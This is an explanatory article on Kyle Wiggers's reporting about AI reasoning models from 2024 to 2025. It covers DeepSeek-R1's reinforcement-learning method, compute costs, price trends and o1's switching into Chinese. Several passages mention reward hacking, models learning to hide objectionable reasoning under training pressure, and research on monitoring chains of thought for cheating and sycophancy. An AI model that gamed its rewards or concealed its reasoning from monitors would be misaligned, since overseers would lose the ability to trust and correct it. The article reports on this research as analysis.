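# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on AI reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

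## Who is Kyle Wiggers, and what did he report about reasoning models?

Kyle Wiggers is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the technology news sites VentureBeat and TechCrunch. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, arrived during his last nine months at TechCrunch, from September 2024 to June 2025. They scored far higher than their predecessors on mathematics and programming tests, but took longer and used more computing power for each answer. Wiggers reported on several releases, the price of one model, and how much of its reasoning another model displayed.

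Wiggers's earlier employers included the parenting site Fatherly, where he was an SEO editor, and the gadget sites XDA Developers and Digital Trends. He wrote about AI for VentureBeat and joined TechCrunch in March 2022 as a senior reporter. TechCrunch had made him its AI editor by March 13, 2025, according to *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* by Chris Roush (2025), who tracks journalists' moves for the site Talking Biz News. On June 6, Roush (2025) wrote in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job.

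Roush did not name the new employer, but Wiggers's Bluesky profile lists the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 builds its own reasoning models, including Olmo 3 Think 32B, which it described at release as the strongest "fully open" thinking model to date. "Fully open" means that Ai2 published the training data and every intermediate stage along with the finished model. If the profile is right, Wiggers went to work for an organization with a stake in the subject he used to report on, though every article listed below predates the move.

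### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. Each token takes a similar amount of computation, so a model that answers a hard question in one line uses very little computation on it. Researchers showed in 2022 that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" could improve results, because the model then wrote out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, and could build on it. Reasoning models are trained to do this without being asked.

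The training method is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A detailed public account of it is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the R1 model in January 2025 and later revised the text. The simplest case in it is an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from an existing language model and applied reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The loop ran as follows:

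1. The training software takes a question whose answer it can check and places it in a template. The template asks for the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own tags.
2. The model writes 16 separate responses to the question.
3. A program scores each response. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to responses that use the tags correctly.
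4. The algorithm compares each score with the other scores in the group. A response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A limit on the size of each adjustment, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep training stable.

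As an example of step 4, suppose all 16 responses use the tags correctly, so only accuracy separates them, and 4 are right. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard question changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve some of the time.

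The reward depends only on the final answer and the tags, but the adjustment applies to the whole response, including the chain of thought. Habits that appear more often in correct responses, such as checking a result or trying another approach, therefore tend to become more common. DeepSeek reported this pattern in R1-Zero. Its responses grew longer during training, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over earlier work.

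DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model generated about 5.3 million responses in total. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts.

DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 training steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both response length and accuracy at that point to the change. The paper's claim that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" therefore needs a qualification. The model learned to write longer responses without being instructed to, but the engineers set the maximum length.

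DeepSeek scored answers with simple rules rather than a second neural network because a network is easier to exploit. A model under heavy training can find outputs that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Rules can check an equation or a program but not an essay, so R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning was also hard to read. For R1, the released model, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples at the start, then a round of ordinary training on good responses, and then a second stage of reinforcement learning. That last stage included learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

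OpenAI released o1-preview first, on September 12, 2024, but disclosed much less. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), names large-scale reinforcement learning as the method but does not describe the rewards. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing, which is close to what DeepSeek later described. In OpenAI's tests, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks. These results also fit the idea that this training helps most where answers can be checked.

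OpenAI also decided to show users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the raw text for signs of misbehavior. Such monitoring works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer, and OpenAI (2024) called that an open research question in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, its safety report on the full model. Because only OpenAI could inspect the raw text, reporters writing about o1 could not examine its most distinctive feature themselves.

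### What more computation buys

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, and both show accuracy rising with compute. OpenAI wrote only that performance "smoothly improves" and gave no formula. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge described the training chart as roughly a straight line and the test-time gains as similar or even larger.

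A straight line on such a chart means that accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(compute)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For example, if every doubling added 5 points, a model that started at 50% would need 4 times the compute to reach 60%, 16 times to reach 70% and 64 times to reach 80%. The relation can't hold indefinitely, since no score exceeds 100%. OpenAI's charts are good evidence that extra thinking helped o1 with contest mathematics, but they cover a single model family on a single exam, so they are much weaker evidence about the slope on other tasks.

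A longer chain of thought is one way to spend test-time compute. Another is to generate many responses and pick from among them, and here OpenAI gave actual figures for the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Average score out of 15 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.1 | 74% |
| Most common answer among 64 responses | 12.5 | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 responses, ranked by a learned scoring function | 13.9 | 93% |

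o1's score rose by 1.4 questions from the first row to the second, with 64 times as many responses, and by another 1.4 from the second to the third, with roughly 16 times as many again. The last row also used a different method of selection, so this isn't a clean measurement of how the score rises with the number of responses, but each gain clearly took many times more responses. GPT-4o averaged 1.8 questions on the same exam, so o1 had most of its advantage with a single response.

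Selection matters as much as the number of attempts. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding. The system generated many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50, the limit under the rules. It scored 213 points using a strategy to choose the 50, and OpenAI estimated that choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, without any selection strategy. With 10,000 tries, the contest's grader does the selecting, so the result shows that the candidates included good programs, but a user without such a grader would still have to find them.

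### The releases, and the articles on record

Other companies followed OpenAI within weeks. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on November 20, 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview later that month, publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) but not its data or training method. Google released its first Gemini model with a visible thinking stage in December. By the middle of 2025, leading labs normally offered a reasoning mode.

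Over those months, companies also began letting customers choose and pay for more test-time compute. With o1-preview, OpenAI decided how long the model would reason. In December 2024, subscribers to a new, more expensive plan got a "pro" version of the full o1, which used more compute to give better answers. The smaller o3-mini, released in January 2025, had low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering, and users could adjust how many tokens it used. Alibaba's Qwen3 could switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. OpenAI recommended o3-pro for hard questions where reliability mattered more than speed and waiting a few minutes was acceptable.

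The table lists these releases alongside the articles that bibliographic records credit to Wiggers. This account of his reporting is based on such records and on other outlets' reports, not on the articles themselves.

| Date | Release or announcement | Wiggers article on record |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini | None |
| November 2024 | Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview | November 27, on the release |
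| December 5, 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | None |
| December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | None |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and o3-mini | December 20, on the announcement, with Maxwell Zeff |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | None |
| January 31, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | February 6, on OpenAI's decision to show more of the model's reasoning |
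| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None |
| March 2025 | OpenAI offers o1-pro to developers | March 19, on its price, the highest OpenAI had charged |
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini | None |
| April 28, 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 | April 28, on the release |
| June 10, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-pro | June 10, on the release |

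That makes six articles, four about OpenAI and two about Alibaba. Wiggers may have written more, because the records are reference lists, which cite only the stories that support a particular sentence. "None" in the table means that no record has turned up, so the table doesn't show that he ignored a release or had little interest in DeepSeek or Anthropic.

Several TechCrunch reporters covered reasoning models, so a TechCrunch story about one is not necessarily by Wiggers. Zeff, who shared the byline on the o3 announcement, wrote a February 5, 2025, article alone about researchers who had built an open rival to o1 for under $50. Wiggers also covered other AI topics. He is credited in records from the same period with a story on Alibaba models that could operate computers and phones, and in an earlier one, from May 2024, with a story on an iPhone app and a business plan from Anthropic.

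Even so, the six articles cover more than product launches. The February article was about what users could see of a model's reasoning, and the March one was about what developers had to pay for it. The December article came out almost four months before OpenAI released the full o3, so readers could not yet try the model. The last of the six, on o3-pro, appeared in the week that Roush had given for Wiggers's departure.

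## What did reasoning models cost to run and to test?

On March 19, 2025, Wiggers reported on the price of o1-pro, which OpenAI had just opened to developers. They pay by the token, with one rate for input (the text they send) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes). The rates on OpenAI's *o1-pro* page are $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. Both are ten times the rates on OpenAI's *o1* page, $15 and $60. The bill for one question is:

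cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

An answer with 10,000 output tokens costs $6 on o1-pro and 60 cents on o1. A 1,000-token question adds 15 cents on o1-pro.

Providers bill the chain of thought as output, even if the customer sees only a summary of it. On the day of Wiggers's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked o1-pro to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The response used 1,459 output tokens and cost about 89 cents. Reasoning used 960 of those tokens, which cost about 58 cents. The share spent on reasoning is often higher in newer models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across many models and benchmarks. The share also depends on the effort setting. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 76.7% at high effort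 to 85.5% at extra-high.

### The bills for testing

In April 2025 TechCrunch reported how much Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, had spent running several of them on popular benchmarks. The figures below come from *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a summary of that story by DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder, Andrew Ng, is an investor in Artificial Analysis.

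| Model | Type | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | $2,767 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | $1,485 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | $345 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | $141 |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | $109 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | $81 |

Running seven benchmarks cost about 25 times as much for o1 as for GPT-4o. In those tests, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o, a ratio of 8. The cost averaged about $63 per million tokens for o1 and $20 for GPT-4o, a ratio of about 3.2. Most of the difference therefore came from the length of o1's output, and a smaller part from its higher price per token.

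Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 on more than 80 others, an average of about $430 for each reasoning model and less than $30 for each of the others. A few models account for most of the gap. If the four reasoning models in the table are among the 12, they cost about $4,700 together, and the remaining eight averaged less than $60 each, which is below the bill for GPT-4o. A reasoning model could therefore be cheap to test if it was small or its tokens were cheap. The expensive ones were the leading models, whose scores mattered most. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't give its limit on reasoning tokens.

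These sums are small for an AI company but not for everyone who might want to check its results. A lab usually publishes benchmark scores when it announces a model, and an outsider who wants to confirm them has to pay for the tokens. One run is often not enough, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Ten runs of the suite on o1 would have cost about $28,000. Adjustable reasoning effort raises the cost further because each setting needs its own test. If fewer groups can afford this testing, more scores will come only from the developer, which also chose the settings.

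### The price of o3's record

A test of o3 cost much more. The nonprofit ARC Prize ran it for OpenAI's December 2024 announcement, using its own benchmark of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two configurations, which OpenAI specified, on 100 puzzles outside the public set:

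| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The high-compute run used about 172 times as much computation. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. OpenAI had not explained how o3 chose an answer, and ARC Prize could only guess that some kind of evaluator model guided the choice.

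The cost of running o3 on ARC-AGI was a guess at first, because o3 had no price yet. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that ARC Prize had by then disclosed a cost of $6,677 for a low-compute run on 400 public puzzles, but no cost for the high-compute run. On the other 100 puzzles, the low-compute estimate was about $20 each. Multiplying that by 172 gives about $3,400 a puzzle, the figure that then circulated for the high-compute run, often rounded to $3,000.

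On March 24, 2025, five days after Wiggers's article on o1-pro, ARC Prize revised its estimates of what o3 cost to run. Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, explained in a thread on X that ARC Prize had found its assumed price for o3 was a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model. ARC Prize so used o1-pro's price as a stand-in until OpenAI set one for o3. The low-compute estimate rose from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and Ord inferred that the high-compute estimate had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* also reported the $30,000 figure and said that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. By then the high-compute result was missing from ARC Prize's leaderboard chart, which showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

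ARC Prize changed the price again on December 10, 2025, this time to the $80 per million output tokens on OpenAI's *o3-pro* page. Since the number of tokens is known, anyone can reproduce all three estimates:

| Assumed price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

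ARC Prize's current table therefore shows about $4,560 where readers of the 2025 coverage might expect $30,000. ARC Prize seems to have missed one row in the last update, which still gives $66,772 for the low-compute run on the public puzzles. That figure is ten times the one in Willison's note and matches o1-pro's price.

Using o1-pro's price to estimate o3's cost was reasonable in March 2025, because o1-pro was the most expensive model OpenAI sold, it also worked by using extra computation, and there was little reason to expect a stronger model to cost less. But OpenAI has not explained how o1-pro uses its extra computation. If it makes several hidden attempts and its higher price per token covers them, then applying that price to all 1,024 of o3's attempts counts some of the computation twice. All three figures estimate what a customer would have paid, and OpenAI's own spending could have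 been much higher or lower.

After the revision, Ord was less impressed by the step from o1 to o3, because at the new price o3 was barely above the trend that o1 had set for score against cost. The later price of $80 brought the estimates most of the way back to their original level, which removes much of the support for that view. Ord's other conclusion, about the amount of work o3 did, doesn't depend on price. With 1,024 attempts of about 137 pages each, o3 wrote roughly 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

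The return on the extra attempts was also low. Even at $80 per million tokens, the high-compute run cost about $453,000 more than the low-compute one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. It said the low-compute result wasn't yet economical either, but expected the cost to improve "quite dramatically" within months or years.

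### What happened to prices

Many people had told Ord that the price would soon come down, and for a fixed level of performance it did. In April 2025 the technology site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's new o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI for about 5 cents a puzzle, while o1-pro cost about $11 a puzzle for a comparable result. That made o4-mini about 220 times cheaper, a month after o1-pro reached developers. The comparison is approximate because ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the 5-cent figure for a second, harder set of puzzles.

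One pair of models could be an exception, so a trend needs more data. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first posted in November 2025, combined benchmark scores with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price at the time, which takes account of the longer output of reasoning models. They then fitted this equation:

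log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the change in price over time for models with the same score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of a given result fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME-style mathematics. The 90% intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for the mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the estimate is 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

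Part of the decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To separate out these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights, which leave little room for a markup because any company can host them. After also adjusting for hardware prices, they attributed a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a later and higher estimate. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The decline slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

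Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. (They call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give is that of o3-mini.) These are again the prices customers paid. As Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out under the article, AI companies have been making losses, so some of the fall may be a subsidy from investors.

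Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark, by contrast, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. In their example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, the record becomes ten times as expensive. The range should be treated with caution because they had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, though, they also found that scores among price-competitive models improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of the test constant.

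More recent figures follow the same pattern. *Razavi-Bench* (November 2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, compares scores with the cost of 150 answers. A score of about 88% cost less than $3 and about 95% cost $8, but the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. Gemini 4 Carbon, the top scorer, wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. Nearly two-thirds of the questions could be answered for about a cent each, so the price of the top model mattered only to people who needed the last few points.

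Testers of new models belong to the second group, because the models worth checking are usually the latest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, and that SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars for some models. They argued that these costs exclude academic groups and leave testing to private firms like Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data. Testers may also get help from the labs. ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for credits toward its April 2025 tests of o3 and o4-mini. Such help could give a lab some influence over which tests take place, though it need not bias the results.

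Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* against waiting for prices to fall. Thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, but a capability that is expensive today may soon be cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Testers who wait until they can afford such testing will learn what a model can do at about the same time as everyone else.

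### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The price per token, the subject of Wiggers's article, has turned out to be a poor guide to what a customer pays. In October 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 pro for another drawing of a pelican. At $120 per million output tokens, the model cost a fifth as much per token as o1-pro, but it used 9,205 tokens, about six times as many, so the drawing cost $1.10 instead of 89 cents. List prices have also fallen and then risen from one model to the next. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the output prices in September 2026 as $60 per million tokens for o1, $8 for o3 and $30 for the newer GPT-5.5.

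*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what eight models cost to run on nine sets of tasks, pairing each model with every other on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Across all the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini's list price was 78% lower.

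One AIME problem shows how this happens. Both models solved it correctly, by a similar method:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

To check whether thinking tokens generally caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without those tokens. The average number of reversals per task set fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs.

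In the study's most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, despite a lower list price. But Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without extended thinking. Among models that all reasoned at length, the largest gap cited is a factor of 6.2. The study compares total bills, not the cost per correct answer, so a model with a high bill may still have been worth the money.

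In May 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the work to 12 sets of tasks, including some that take models many steps, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. They found a second cause in the multi-step tasks, where one model may take ten times as many steps as another to finish the same job.

Customers can't easily predict their bills. When Chen and colleagues sent the same AIME questions to three models six times each, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. Even a perfect forecast of a question's average cost would often be wrong about a single answer. Chen and colleagues recommended that providers itemize the cost of each request and that customers test models on samples of their own work before choosing one.

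## Why did o1 sometimes "think" in Chinese?

In January 2025, users of o1 noticed that parts of its displayed reasoning were in Chinese, although they had written to it in English. Rishab Jain posted an example on X on January 9 from o1 pro, the version that used more computation, and wrote that none of the five or more messages in the conversation was in Chinese. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?* quotes a similar post from January 5. TechSpot reported that other users saw Persian and other languages, on tasks from simple counting to complex problems. The displayed reasoning began in English and switched partway through, but the final answer was in English. OpenAI gave Gizmodo no immediate explanation and had issued no official statement when TechSpot covered the story. TechCrunch also covered it, but that article isn't among the six credited to Wiggers in records.

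### What users could see

The screenshots showed only the summary that ChatGPT displayed instead of o1's raw chain of thought. A separate mechanism produced that summary, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). Developers who paid by the token got no reasoning text at all. Chinese text in a screenshot therefore has at least two possible origins: o1 wrote Chinese and the summarizer kept it, or o1 wrote English and the summarizer changed the language. The summarizer could also have turned Chinese reasoning into English. The screenshots are good evidence that the system produced Chinese text, but they can't show how much of o1's reasoning was in Chinese or how often this happened.

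OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed several reasons for hiding the raw text without ranking them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the main reason was to protect the chain of thought from "supervision pressure". If a company trains the reasoning itself to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out whatever its trainers would object to. Pachocki gave a secondary reason as well, which was to prevent distillation, in which competitors train their models on another model's output.

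On February 6, 2025, four weeks after Jain's post, Wiggers reported that OpenAI had decided to show more of the reasoning of o3-mini, a newer and smaller model. Seeing more of o3-mini's reasoning couldn't explain the January screenshots, which came from o1.

### The explanations and what they predict

Two of the explanations involved training data. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, asked whether closed developers were using open datasets, an area that Chinese groups dominated. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to data-labeling firms. Xiao wrote that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy expert-level reasoning data for science, mathematics and coding, and that many of the suppliers are in China because of cost and the availability of experts. He also said the switching was common among the latest models, not just o1,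 when they worked on hard problems.

Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the behavior to being bilingual. Wang prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese, where each digit is one syllable, but thinks about unconscious bias in English, the language in which Wang first learned about it. A model might likewise form associations between subjects and languages in training. Gizmodo quotes the AI engineer Rohan Paul, who suggested that some languages need fewer tokens or suit certain problems better. Matthew Guzdial, an assistant professor at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that the model doesn't know that languages are different and that "it's all just text to it."

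These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Chinese training data, whether open or purchased (Delangue, Xiao) | The language of the training examples determines the language of the reasoning. If labeling firms are the cause, switches to Chinese should be most common in science, mathematics and coding. |
| Learned associations (Wang) | The language depends on the subject, whatever language the user writes in. |
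| Efficiency (Paul) | Switching saves tokens or improves answers, so preventing it has a cost. |
| All languages are text (Guzdial) | The model switches unless training discourages it, and not toward any particular language. |

Chinese data alone can't explain the reports that o1 also "thought" in Persian. Wang's point about syllables applies to people but not directly to a model, which processes tokens and doesn't pronounce them.

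Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at Ai2, objected that outsiders couldn't back up such observations because deployed systems like o1 are too opaque. Testing Xiao's explanation, for example, would require o1's training data and raw chains of thought, and OpenAI had published neither. Soldaini saw this as a case for transparency. Ai2 has an interest in that conclusion because it publishes its own training data, but the objection is correct about o1. Wiggers later went to work at Ai2, according to his profile.

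### Language mixing in open models

Researchers can run such tests on open models. The best-documented example of language mixing is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Its reward ignored the content of the reasoning, so a correct answer scored the same whether the model switched languages or stayed in English. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that these two languages appeared because the underlying model's training data were mostly Chinese and English.

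When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 800 words in the target language earns 0.8 points, which the training software adds to the other rewards. If a right answer is worth 1 point, and ignoring the points for tags, a right answer with that chain of thought scores 1.8, while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language scores 1. A right answer never scores below a wrong one, however mixed its language, but among right answers, those that use the target language most consistently score highest. Differences in language now provide a training signal even when every response to a question is right.

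To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. The reward kept language consistency stable, whereas the model otherwise mixed languages more and more as training went on. Scores on the mathematics benchmark were comparable, but the reward slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer readable text. It also filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples for a later stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators had already corrected the R1-Zero reasoning that went into R1's starting examples. Despite these measures, R1 might reason in English when a question was in a language other than Chinese or English.

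This result fits Guzdial's explanation well, since language mixing increased when nothing discouraged it. It only weakly supports the efficiency explanation. If Chinese were a better language for calculation, preventing the switch should have reduced mathematics performance most, but only coding performance fell. But DeepSeek ran the comparison on one small model, and a larger model's performance might fall more.

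*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, the Alibaba model whose release Wiggers had covered in November 2024, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It found mixed languages in 77.4% of answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of answers to English prompts, or about three problems. Most switches therefore went from Chinese to English, the reverse of what o1's users reported, even though a Chinese company had built the model and the subject was mathematics. Some were stock phrases, such as "Final answer" in an otherwise Chinese response. The figure for English prompts is the closest match to o1's situation. If o1 switched about as rarely, its many users would still have produced plenty of screenshots.

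Training examples strongly affect which language a model reasons in. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a model that had learned to reason from English examples, on questions in four languages. At least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. In most of the rest, s1 quoted a phrase from the question in the original language and then discussed it, which it had learned to do from quotations in the English examples. This is what the data explanations predict, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used Chinese examples.

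Difficulty matters as well. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in a chain of thought:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each language's share of the text. The entropy is 0 if the model uses one language, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two languages and 1 for an even split. Entropy rose with task difficulty across models and languages, and mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. QwQ's longer chains of thought also contained slightly more switches per token. Xiao's remark about hard problems fits these results, but the reports of o1 switching during simple counting tasks do not.

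Some language mixing may improve answers. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained versions of two small models to reason about Korean questions in English, in Korean, or in a deliberate mixture that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean and put the rest in English. The mixture scored highest for both models. It preserved the exact wording of the question while the model reasoned in its stronger language, an advantage that wouldn't apply when someone asked o1 a question in English.

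The largest study here, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), started with 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models in 18 languages, then trained three models under 120 conditions to change how they switched languages. Across more than 80,000 chains of thought, correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mainly in English, when switches preserved the meaning, and when the mix of languages was more even, though the first and last of these findings are hard to reconcile. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and harder questions produce more mixing, so difficulty may explain part of the link between frequent switching and errors.

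The open-model results favor a combination of Guzdial's explanation and the data explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer does not reward a model for staying in one language, and the training data largely determine which other languages it uses. Efficiency may contribute in some cases. Wang's idea is harder to judge because much of this work used mathematics, and a proper test would compare different subjects.

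None of this establishes why o1 switched languages. OpenAI has not disclosed the languages in o1's training data, whether Chinese firms labeled any of it, or whether it used a language reward in training. The open models also switched mostly toward English, while o1's users saw it switch away from English. Only OpenAI could compare o1's raw chains of thought with its training data.

### Why readable reasoning matters

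Reasoning in Chinese is still readable to people who know the language and to other models. But training that rewards only right answers does not reward readability, so it could in principle produce text that nobody can follow, which would remove a useful safety check. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the chance to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They regarded the method as valuable but imperfect.

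OpenAI later tested how well monitoring a model's chain of thought works in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually a second model, to predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it is cheating. In some of the 13 evaluations, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than watching only actions and final answers. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user.

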